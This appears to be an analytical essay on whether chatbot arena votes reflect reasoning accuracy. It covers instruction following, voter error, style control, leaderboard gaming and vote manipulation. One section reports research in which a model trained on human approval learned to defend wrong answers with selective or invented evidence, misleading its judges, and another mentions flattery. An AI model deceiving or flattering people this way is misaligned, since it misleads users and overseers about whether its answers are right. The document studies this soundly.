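Across the 23 finished models, however, the published scores give a correlation of ρ = 0.84 between obedience and accuracy on the same problems without added rules. That is slightly higher than the correlation in the syllogism study. This figure alone doesn't show that obedience underlies mathematical reasoning, because differences in general ability would produce the same pattern. The training results suggest that stronger models tend to be better at both, but that improving one ability in a particular model doesn't automatically improve the other.

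Reasoning models also often fail to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested six of them and found that they followed instructions 57.3% of the time in their final answers but only 15.6% of the time in their reasoning. None reasoned entirely in capital letters when told to. They were also less likely to comply on harder problems, where following instructions should matter most if it is the source of good reasoning.

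### Training a model to obey

Pyatkin and colleagues ran the reverse experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to follow rules that a program could check. Its IFBench score rose by 19 points, but its scores on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, with two falling slightly.

The training also made the model's answers less appealing to an LLM judge. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge compares its answers with another model's, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues explain that the trained models tend to prioritize the rule over the task. If asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, such a model will try to avoid repetition even if the recipe suffers, though a person might well prefer a usable recipe that repeats some words.

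This is evidence against both claims, since a large gain in instruction following improved neither reasoning nor preference. But the experiment tested one small model, with an LLM judge instead of human voters, and the training may have pushed instruction following too far. Pyatkin and colleagues recommend adding a reward for answers people would like.

By contrast, an earlier stage of Tülu's training, which taught the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, raised its IFBench score from 20.7 to 25.5, its AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5 and its GSM8K mathematics score from 76.2 to 84.3. Broad training can therefore improve instruction following, preference scores and some kinds of reasoning together, even though narrow training in instruction following doesn't improve the other two.

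### When reasoning helps a model obey

Step-by-step reasoning can help a model follow instructions or make it worse at following them. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports cases of both from a manual review of more than 1,500 test prompts.

Huang and colleagues tested a newer model, NVIDIA's assistant, which is the reference model in their arena, with its reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised the IFBench score from 33.3% to 74.7% and also raised scores on tests of science and general knowledge. The table compares this result with the training experiments.

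| Source | Change | Obedience | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason | 16.0% → 7.6% | 13.6% → 32.8% (mathematics) |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B reminded of the rules | 43.8% → 59.3% | 70.0% → 63.8% (mathematics) |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Tülu 3 trained to obey | 25.5% → 44.6% | 84.3% → 83.2% (GSM8K) |
| Huang and colleagues | NVIDIA's assistant with reasoning turned on | 33.3% → 74.7% | 66.0% → 75.3% (GPQA Diamond) |

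The last row suggests that the cause can run the other way, with better reasoning improving instruction following. This makes sense for IFBench rules such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. A model has to plan, count and revise to follow such a rule, and a hidden draft gives it room to do so. A high IFBench score therefore partly reflects reasoning ability, so we should expect some correlation between IFBench and reasoning scores even if following instructions doesn't improve reasoning.

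### Rules about format and rules of the task

The instruction-following explanation could still hold, because these studies may test the wrong kind of instruction. Avoiding commas has little to do with logic. The syllogism prompt contained a more relevant instruction, to call an argument correct only if its conclusion follows from its premises. A model can fail to avoid commas and still apply that definition strictly.

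This objection is reasonable, and none of the training experiments addresses it directly. But it makes the explanation less informative. If "following instructions" includes judging validity when the prompt asks for it, then accuracy on syllogisms is itself the measure of instruction following, so instruction following can't explain that accuracy. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure instruction following on other tasks, such as applying an invented definition or setting aside a familiar fact when told to, and then check whether models that do this well also win more votes.

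### How formatting gets into accuracy

Instruction following can also raise benchmark scores without improving a model's reasoning. A scoring program gives credit only for right answers it can read, so the score is a product of two things:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{share solved} \times \text{share of solved problems with a readable answer}$$

Suppose two models each solve 80% of the problems, but one formats 99% of its right answers properly and the other only 75%. Their measured accuracies will be 79% and 60%, although they reason equally well. If arena voters also dislike answers that ignore formatting requests, the first model will rank higher in both measured accuracy and human preference.

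Missing answer lines ruined the GPQA score of the model trained by Step 5 Preview, and Huang and colleagues' results include a second case. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 left the line out of 1,335 of its 1,584 answers, often because its reasoning never finished, and scored 10.3%. About 65% of the 249 answers with the line were right. The model probably finished easier questions more often, so 65% is too high an estimate of its ability, but 10.3% is surely too low.

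Format rules can also make a model get the answer itself wrong, which even a perfect answer-reading program would not fix. Fu and colleagues scored mathematical accuracy separately from compliance with the rules, and 21 of their 23 models solved fewer problems once the rules were added. The accuracy of one small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell from 52.9% to 31.7%.

The instruction-following explanation is partly right, because accuracy scores partly measure whether a model follows the benchmark's format. This should matter most for small or lightly trained models. A model that gets 99% of the syllogisms right makes almost no formatting errors, so differences in formatting can't explain much about the order of the leading models.

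### A test of the whole explanation

Researchers could test both claims together by calculating the partial correlation between arena rating and reasoning accuracy, holding a separate instruction-following score constant. If instruction following fully explains the link, this correlation should be close to zero.

Huang and colleagues don't report this figure, but their published scores for the ten first-stage models are enough to calculate it here. Arena rating without style control had a correlation of 0.77 with GPQA Diamond and 0.57 with IFBench, and the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.46 with each other. If instruction following were the only link, ratings and GPQA scores should have a correlation of about 0.57 × 0.46 = 0.26. The partial correlation is

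$$\frac{0.77 - 0.57 \times 0.46}{\sqrt{(1-0.57^2)(1-0.46^2)}} \approx 0.69$$

Taken at face value, this result means instruction following explains little of the agreement. But with ten models and one variable held constant, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from chance. The approximate 95% confidence interval for this result is −0.03 to 0.94.

The result also depends heavily on one model's formatting. The Step-trained model ranked third on IFBench, which sets elaborate requirements, but broke GPQA's simple format rule in almost every answer. Ranking it third or fourth on GPQA, as its readable answers suggest, would lower the partial correlation to 0.28 or 0.42. The model's uneven performance across the two tests also suggests that instruction following isn't a single skill.

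IFBench also barely distinguished the ten models. Their scores ranged from 21.3% to 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. With 300 prompts, each score has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so much of the difference between models may be noise.

Noise of this kind can hide a real link. Suppose true instruction-following ability has a correlation of 0.9 with both arena rating and accuracy and fully explains the 0.81 correlation between them. If half the variation in the measured instruction-following scores is noise, those scores will correlate at only about 0.64 with each. The partial correlation will then be (0.81 − 0.405)/(1 − 0.405), or 0.68, which is almost the same as the figure from the real data, even though instruction following fully explains the correlation in this example.

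### How many models the test needs

The test would need far more than ten models to be convincing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 35 models, or about 90 for a correlation of 0.3. Showing that instruction following explains the whole link is harder, because researchers would have to rule out any sizeable remaining correlation. If the true partial correlation is zero, estimating it to within 0.2 takes about 100 models, or more if many come from the same few developers.

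Arena already has ratings for more than 400 models. Researchers would still have to give the same models a long instruction-following test with both simple and elaborate requests, and a reasoning test that accepts correct answers in varied formats. They would also need a measure of general ability from other benchmarks. Without it, a partial correlation near zero could mean that the instruction-following score was just a proxy for general ability, a possibility suggested by the correlation of 0.84 in MathIF.

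A training experiment would avoid much of this difficulty. Pyatkin and colleagues already have two versions of the same model, one of which follows instructions far better than the other, though neither is clearly better at reasoning. Having arena users vote between them would test directly whether that kind of instruction following wins votes. A second experiment could train one version of a model on invented definitions, then test both versions on syllogisms to see whether learning to apply a stated rule improves logic.

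## Whether voters reward correct reasoning or its presentation

Arena visitors judge one pair of answers at a time, so whether they reward presentation over correct reasoning depends on how they vote when one answer is wrong. A correlation across models can't show how they vote in those cases, because an arena may rank models by accuracy even if its visitors miss most errors.

Suppose model A solves 90% of a set of problems and model B solves 70%, and they make their mistakes independently. A alone is right on 27% of the problems and B alone on 7%. On the remaining 66% they are both right or both wrong, and the votes split evenly. Voters who always spotted the error would give A 60% of all votes. Voters who noticed only one error in five, and otherwise voted at random, would give A 52%.

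With a few thousand votes, A would rank first either way, but its lead would be 14 rating points instead of 70. A slight advantage in tone or layout could then give B the higher rating.

### How often voters pick the better answer

In their 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to serve as experts and rejudge comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. The original voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to voters' mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

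Those percentages sound high partly because everyone usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama 2, it won 81.2% of the crowd's votes and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two people choosing independently at those rates would agree on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75% of comparisons. The crowd and the expert agreed on 73%.

The crowd agreed with an expert 77% of the time, averaged over both weaker models and both experts, compared with about 71% expected by chance (an estimate that ignores ties). The crowd was clearly right about which model was better overall, but much less reliable at identifying the comparisons in which the weaker model had given the better answer.

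Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did a similar check in *Search Arena* on votes for models that search the web. Three experts rejudged 100 comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, since only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted.

Unlike the previous two checks, *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) focused specifically on reasoning. It used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions selected from Chatbot Arena. Three language models scored the answers on 12 qualities, such as correctness, completeness and repetition. The researchers then trained a program to predict the votes from these scores and measured how much each quality contributed to its predictions. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors.

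This suggests that voters respond to correct reasoning, or at least to something closely related. But Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", and plausibility scores from one of the three scoring models predicted votes better than its correctness scores did. When the researchers scored a sample of answers themselves, completeness and plausibility ranked highest and correctness fourth. They also had no answer key, and a convincing explanation can lead a language model to score a wrong answer as correct, so the models' correctness scores may partly measure plausibility.

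In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked facts by hand in 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with language models and rated the replies. They spent up to 30 minutes on each claim. Only 12 of the responses they identified contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors.

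Two cases can't show how common this is. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. One user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up, but few people could do that on most subjects. In the survey that accompanied the conversations, truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of the 1,500 participants, so people who vote for a wrong answer probably don't know it is wrong.

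An experiment with deliberately flawed answers also suggests that judges penalise factual errors too lightly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare such answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Training a model to be convincing

If people often miss errors, training a model to win their approval could make its errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small model that answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for each choice. The researchers trained it to score highly with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, then asked 35 people to judge its answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes per question and earned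 a bonus for being right.

Training raised the share of answers that people accepted as correct by 9.4 percentage points, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. When the model got a question wrong both before and after training, people accepted its answer 70.2% of the time after training, up from 46.7%. Their overall error rate in judging answers rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, close to the rate expected from guessing. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

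The problem also appeared when Wen and colleagues used a reward model based not on the votes but on judgements of this same task by people with no time limit. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by a similar amount, from 41.0% to 65.1%.

This is the strongest evidence that approval can fail to track accuracy, because the correct answers were known and the judges had a reason to get them right. But the judges saw one answer at a time, while an arena visitor sees two and may notice an error when they disagree. The passages were also about 5,000 tokens long, too long to read carefully in three minutes. People may do better on short problems such as the weekend puzzle, where they can check the dates themselves.

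### How style control works

Arena can't check whether each answer is right, but it can use a method called style control to adjust its ratings for some features of how answers look. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, and Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as estimating what people would prefer if every answer had the same style.

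The method measures each answer's length in tokens and counts its headers, list items and bold phrases. For each feature, it takes the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Here *f* is the length or count for each answer. Using a share means 40 tokens against 20 counts as a big difference, while 520 against 500 counts as a small one. If neither answer has the feature, the difference is zero. The method then divides *d* by its standard deviation across all votes to get a standardised difference, *z*, which puts the four features on the same scale.

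The last step adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

As before, ξ is a model's strength. Each coefficient γ (gamma) measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. A program finds the strengths and coefficients together, choosing the values that make the actual votes most probable.

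In the weekend puzzle, a friendly answer gives "four" and a plainer one correctly gives "five". The table uses LMSYS's 2024 coefficients (0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold). The counts and standard deviations (0.25 for length and 0.5 for the rest) are invented.

| Feature | "Four" (wrong) | "Five" (right) | *d* | *z* | γ × *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 150 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.498 |
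| Headers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.048 |
| Bold phrases | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.019 |
| List items | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.565. If the two models are equally strong, the wrong answer's chance of winning under the formula is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.565</sup>), or 64%. Its style has the same effect as a lead of 98 rating points.

Now suppose the first model always writes in this style and wins 70% of its votes against the second. Without style control, it would be rated 147 points higher. Style control attributes 98 of those points to style, which reduces its lead to 49.

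Style control adjusts only for the features it measures. Its formula doesn't include which answer was right, so a vote for a wrong answer keeps its full weight. If the wrong answer won because it sounded confident, the vote still counts in favor of the model that wrote it.

In 2024, LMSYS's adjustment for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length mattered far more than formatting in LMSYS's votes, though the two are hard to separate because longer answers usually contain more lists and headers. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

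The coefficients also vary between arenas. In the experiment with ten models trained from one base model, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Huang and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.169 in the first stage of that experiment and 0.394 in the second. The coefficients for lists were 0.294 and 0.222, several times LMSYS's figure. So the size of the adjustment depends on which models are competing and who is voting.

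### Citations and tone

In Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues used the same method to study citations, which have more to do with trust, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. They then used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations against the linked web pages. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Voters seem to have rewarded answers for citing sources without opening the sources themselves.

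*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that neither the reliability nor the political leaning of the cited news outlets significantly affected Search Arena votes.

By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers voting on answers to questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that supported the text. Length also had a smaller coefficient in SciArena (0.141) than in Chatbot Arena (0.25) or Search Arena (0.33).

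Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). The researchers who compared the answers could open the sources, and they preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations overall. Length had no significant effect on their preferences once Hou and colleagues accounted for citations and content.

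Expertise may therefore make people rely less on presentation, although the questions and models in SciArena also differed from those in the other arenas. The type of question matters too. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was less than half as large on simple factual questions as overall.

Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers by tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, the expressive Grok-3 fell in the rankings and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

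Arena didn't measure flattery, which differs from a cheerful tone in that it means praising users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved of flawed answers that were flattering, assertive or long. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an experiment in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate. However, 23% of the people in their survey asked for a helpful, friendly or caring AI, so some voters may intend to reward warmth.

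### Bold text in the French arena

The most detailed study of style in an arena uses votes from Compar:IA, the French government's site. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models, looking only at the text visible when each person voted. Of all the formatting features, bold text was most strongly linked with winning. After accounting for the models and the other formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 54%.

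The link weakened to 11.0% when the researchers also accounted for length and language. The link was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. Adding length and language to the formatting features only slightly increased the share of individual votes predicted correctly, from 63.5% to 64.2%.

Small effects on single votes can still move a model many places in the ranking, because many models have similar ratings. Adjusting for formatting alone left the ratings almost unchanged overall (*r* = 0.985), but Mistral Large dropped from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, which uses a different set of votes, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without style control and first with it.

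GPT-OSS-120B fell 48 places under the full adjustment, further than any other model the researchers mention. Its smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B, was nearly perfect on syllogisms but did poorly on Arena. If the smaller version formats its answers as heavily as the larger one, part of its low rating may come from Arena's own style control, and voters may have liked its answers more than its rank suggests.

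### Whether adjusted ratings track capability better

If style is only a distraction, removing its influence should bring an arena's ratings closer to independent measures of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this on seven such measures. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the original ratings, ratings adjusted for formatting, and ratings adjusted for formatting, length and language.

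| Measure | Models | Original | Formatting | All features | Change from formatting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to 0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to 0.035 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to 0.097 |
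| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to 0.209 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to 0.073 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to 0.199 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered all seven correlations, but the interval for each change includes zero, so the true effect could be zero or a small increase. The agreement across all seven is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests share many models.

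The formatting test could hardly have given a clear answer. If formatting influenced votes but was completely unrelated to capability, the expected correlation after adjustment would be the original correlation divided by the correlation between the original and adjusted ratings. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.967 on the votes used for this comparison, so the correlation with Epoch's index would rise from 0.717 to 0.717/0.967, or about 0.741. That rise of 0.024 is well inside the interval.

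The full adjustment is a better test because it changes the ratings more. The adjusted ratings correlated at 0.931 with the originals, so under the same assumption the correlation with Epoch's index should have risen by about 0.05, to 0.770. Instead it fell by 0.081, with an interval from −0.199 to 0.005. For GPQA Diamond, the expected rise was 0.056, and the interval for the actual change was −0.223 to 0.011.

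These calculations are rough because they apply a figure for all 116 models to the 32 or 38 with benchmark scores. Still, they suggest that length, formatting and vocabulary are related to capability, so the full adjustment probably removed some information about how capable the models are.

### Bias or a sign of quality

Zilinskas and colleagues point out that style control removes a bias if style sways people regardless of an answer's content, but penalises better models if they write more clearly. LMSYS raised the same problem in 2024, using the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

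Length seems to be partly a sign of quality in the French arena. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. If people simply liked more text, the effect wouldn't obviously shrink this much. The drop makes sense if short answers often leave something out, while long ones already cover what the person needs.

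Bold text looks more like a bias, though the evidence is weak. Its link with winning was 30.1% when people voted after one exchange and 7.4% when they voted after continuing the conversation. This may be because bold text matters less once people know more about what a model can do. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or may have found the first answers hard to tell apart.

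Bold text can sway votes unfairly and still help to predict capability. Capable models may use more of it because their developers have learned that people like it, even though it adds nothing to the answers. Removing its influence would then make individual comparisons fairer but make the ranking a worse guide to reasoning accuracy. So if the correlation falls after style control, we still can't tell whether voters were rewarding substance.

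### Changing the style but not the content

Zilinskas and colleagues propose that arenas randomly vary the formatting of answers while keeping the content the same. An arena could show half its visitors an answer with headers and bold text, and show the other half the same words in plain paragraphs. If the formatted version won more often, the formatting must have caused the difference. If it did no better, the link between formatting and winning in existing votes must come from something else, such as better content in the answers that models format heavily.

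Even a clear effect of formatting wouldn't show that it biases voters, because a good layout can help people understand an answer and notice its mistakes. Researchers could test this by pairing a right answer with a wrong one on problems with known solutions. They could show some visitors both answers in plain text, others both answers formatted, and the rest only one formatted. If formatting helps people judge, the right answer should win more often when both are formatted than when both are plain. If formatting only persuades, it should help a wrong answer as much as a right one.

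Length is harder to test this way because a longer answer usually contains more information. Researchers could add repetition and filler to one version of an answer and useful steps to another, then compare how many votes each gains. If the padded version gained as many as the fuller one, that would be good evidence that voters reward length itself.

The experiment would need few votes compared with the number an arena collects. An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 54%, about what the French estimate for bold text implies, requires roughly 1,200 votes. For a shift to 52%, it requires about 4,900. Arena has collected an average of about 7,000 votes a day since it opened.

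## What happens when developers compete for votes

A correlation between votes and accuracy in the models researchers compared may not hold for models whose developers tried to raise their ranking. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

When developers simply try to build better models, the models that reason well also tend to win votes. A developer who mainly wants a high rank can work on whatever wins votes most cheaply, such as longer or friendlier answers. If every developer gained the same number of points this way, the order of the models wouldn't change. The correlation falls when some developers gain more than others for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If the ratings originally had a standard deviation *s*, and these extra gains have a standard deviation *t*, a correlation *r* becomes

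$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + t^2/s^2}}$$

If the extra gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation falls by only about 0.5% on a leaderboard where ratings have a standard deviation of 100. Developers compete hardest among the leading models, where ratings may have a standard deviation of only 10, and there the same gains lower the correlation by about 30%.

### Picking the best of several variants

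A developer can gain points without improving a model. Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants in an arena under codenames and publishes only the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the variant's true strength plus a random error, with a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,000 votes would give. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published rating would be about 15 points too high on average. It would be about 6 points too high with two variants and about 20 with 27.

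In early September 2026, 15 points separated first place from tenth on Arena. A model with a lead of that size would be expected to win 52% of votes against the lower-ranked model.

New votes reduce the excess, because the luck that helped the variant win doesn't affect them. If the chosen variant had 1,000 votes when it was chosen and gets 2,000 more, and the site pools all 3,000, the expected excess falls from 15 points to 5.

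In practice the variants will differ. Suppose all ten are equally accurate, but their true appeal to voters has a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the chance error raises the standard deviation of their ratings to about 22, and the top-rated variant is expected to score 34 points above the average. About 7 of those points are luck, and the other 27 would remain however many new votes were collected, although that variant reasons no better than the rest.

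### Private testing before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that several large companies had tested many private variants of their models on Chatbot Arena. From January to March 2025, they sampled the site's anonymous battles and asked each model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten to Google, and none to academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. Companies could withdraw variants, and the site published scores only for publicly available models.

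Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain by publishing only its best variant. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected in its reply that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The objection is fair because the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while the second requires only 27.

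Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. That estimate is close to the 13 points expected for the best of 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements". But a variant can improve at winning votes without improving at reasoning, so selection could still weaken the link between rankings and reasoning accuracy.

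Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real arena. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose between two such scores will publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 30, so part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

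Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, and that any developer could do the same. Willison, who has no model on the leaderboard, thought Arena's first response failed to address the main issue, which was that developers could pick their best score. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores.

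### Unequal exposure and later rules

The other charges are about how often models appear in battles and who gets the resulting data. The table lists the main charges with Arena's replies and later rules.

| Charge by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply in 2025 | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies test many private variants and publish the best | Any developer may do this, under a policy public since March 2024 | Several variants still allowed; scores with pre-release votes stay "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
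| Google and OpenAI models each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka | The best models appear more often to improve visitors' experience | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments; at least 20% of battles use only public models |
| 205 of 243 public models had almost vanished from battles, but the site listed only 47 as retired | Arena will mark retired models clearly | Public list of retired models |
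| Training on arena data more than doubles a model's win rate | The test used an LLM judge, not arena voters | Arena still shares conversations with developers of unreleased models |

LMArena began listing retired models on 15 June 2025, according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The company also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits it to releasing only a fraction of its data. A newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

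The two sides report different shares of arena data for open models mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data, Google 19.2%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues counted separately the models that developers let people download without releasing everything used to make them. These received another 29.7%, and including them raises the open share to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

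More battles give a model's developer more prompts to learn from, and some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. The extra battles don't directly raise the model's rating, because the rating calculation reweights the votes.

Retiring models can also distort the preference ranking, because a retired model keeps its results on old prompts while the other models are judged on new ones. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. When they retired one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, the final ranking of all four changed. An accuracy test gives every model the same questions, so retirement can make the preference ranking differ from the accuracy ranking.

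### Training on arena data

To test how much arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of training. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and the rest was a general mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena.

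| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, equivalent to a gain of about 200 rating points, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly.

Arena is right that this doesn't show a gain of that size with real voters. ArenaHard prompts also resemble the training data, so some improvement on them was likely. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a test of syllogisms or mathematics would have made the experiment more informative about reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that training can greatly improve a judge's opinion of a model's answers to arena prompts without making the model more accurate elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found something similar with human voters in the second stage of their experiment, where most ratings rose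 but benchmark scores hardly changed. Style control would remove only some gains of this kind.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is the best-known case of a developer trying to win votes. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version reached second place in the arena, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta released a different model for download.

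After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also added the released version to the arena. The Decoder (2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautioned that score differences between neighbouring models were often marginal.

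The released version did fairly well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models in the group's capability index when it was released. It solved 73% of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 50% for a Meta model from July 2024. But it scored only 4% on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

Singh and colleagues counted 243 public models in the arena over the 16 months to April 2025. If most of them were still on the leaderboard, 32nd place was in about the top 13%, similar to 15th of 101. The released version's arena rank therefore agreed with its benchmark results about as well as one could expect, while the experimental version's rank was far too high for the released model.

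It is less clear whether the experimental version also reasoned better, because Meta didn't release it and outside researchers couldn't run the same benchmarks on it. If its accuracy was similar, tuning for votes moved it up about 30 places without making it more accurate. Arena described the model as customised, so luck in choosing among 27 variants would explain only a small part of that rise.

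Arena now requires a developer who wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The rank should therefore apply to the released model, but a developer can still tune that model for votes.

### Careless and dishonest votes

Bad votes can also make an arena's ranking differ from a ranking by accuracy. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of about 55,000 real votes on 64 models with random ones. With 1% random votes, one of the three models they followed moved two places and the other two didn't move. With 10%, one rose five places, one fell five and the third didn't move.

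Random votes mainly shrink the gaps between models. With 10% of votes random, a model that should win 64% of its votes against another wins about 63%, and its lead shrinks from 100 rating points to about 90. On average the order stays the same, but models that were already close can easily swap places.

Dishonest votes are worse because they all push the ranking in the same direction. Each of the three models rose at least four places when 10% of the votes were cast to promote it. Arenas try to prevent dishonest voting with bot detection, limits on votes from one IP address and checks for unusual voters.

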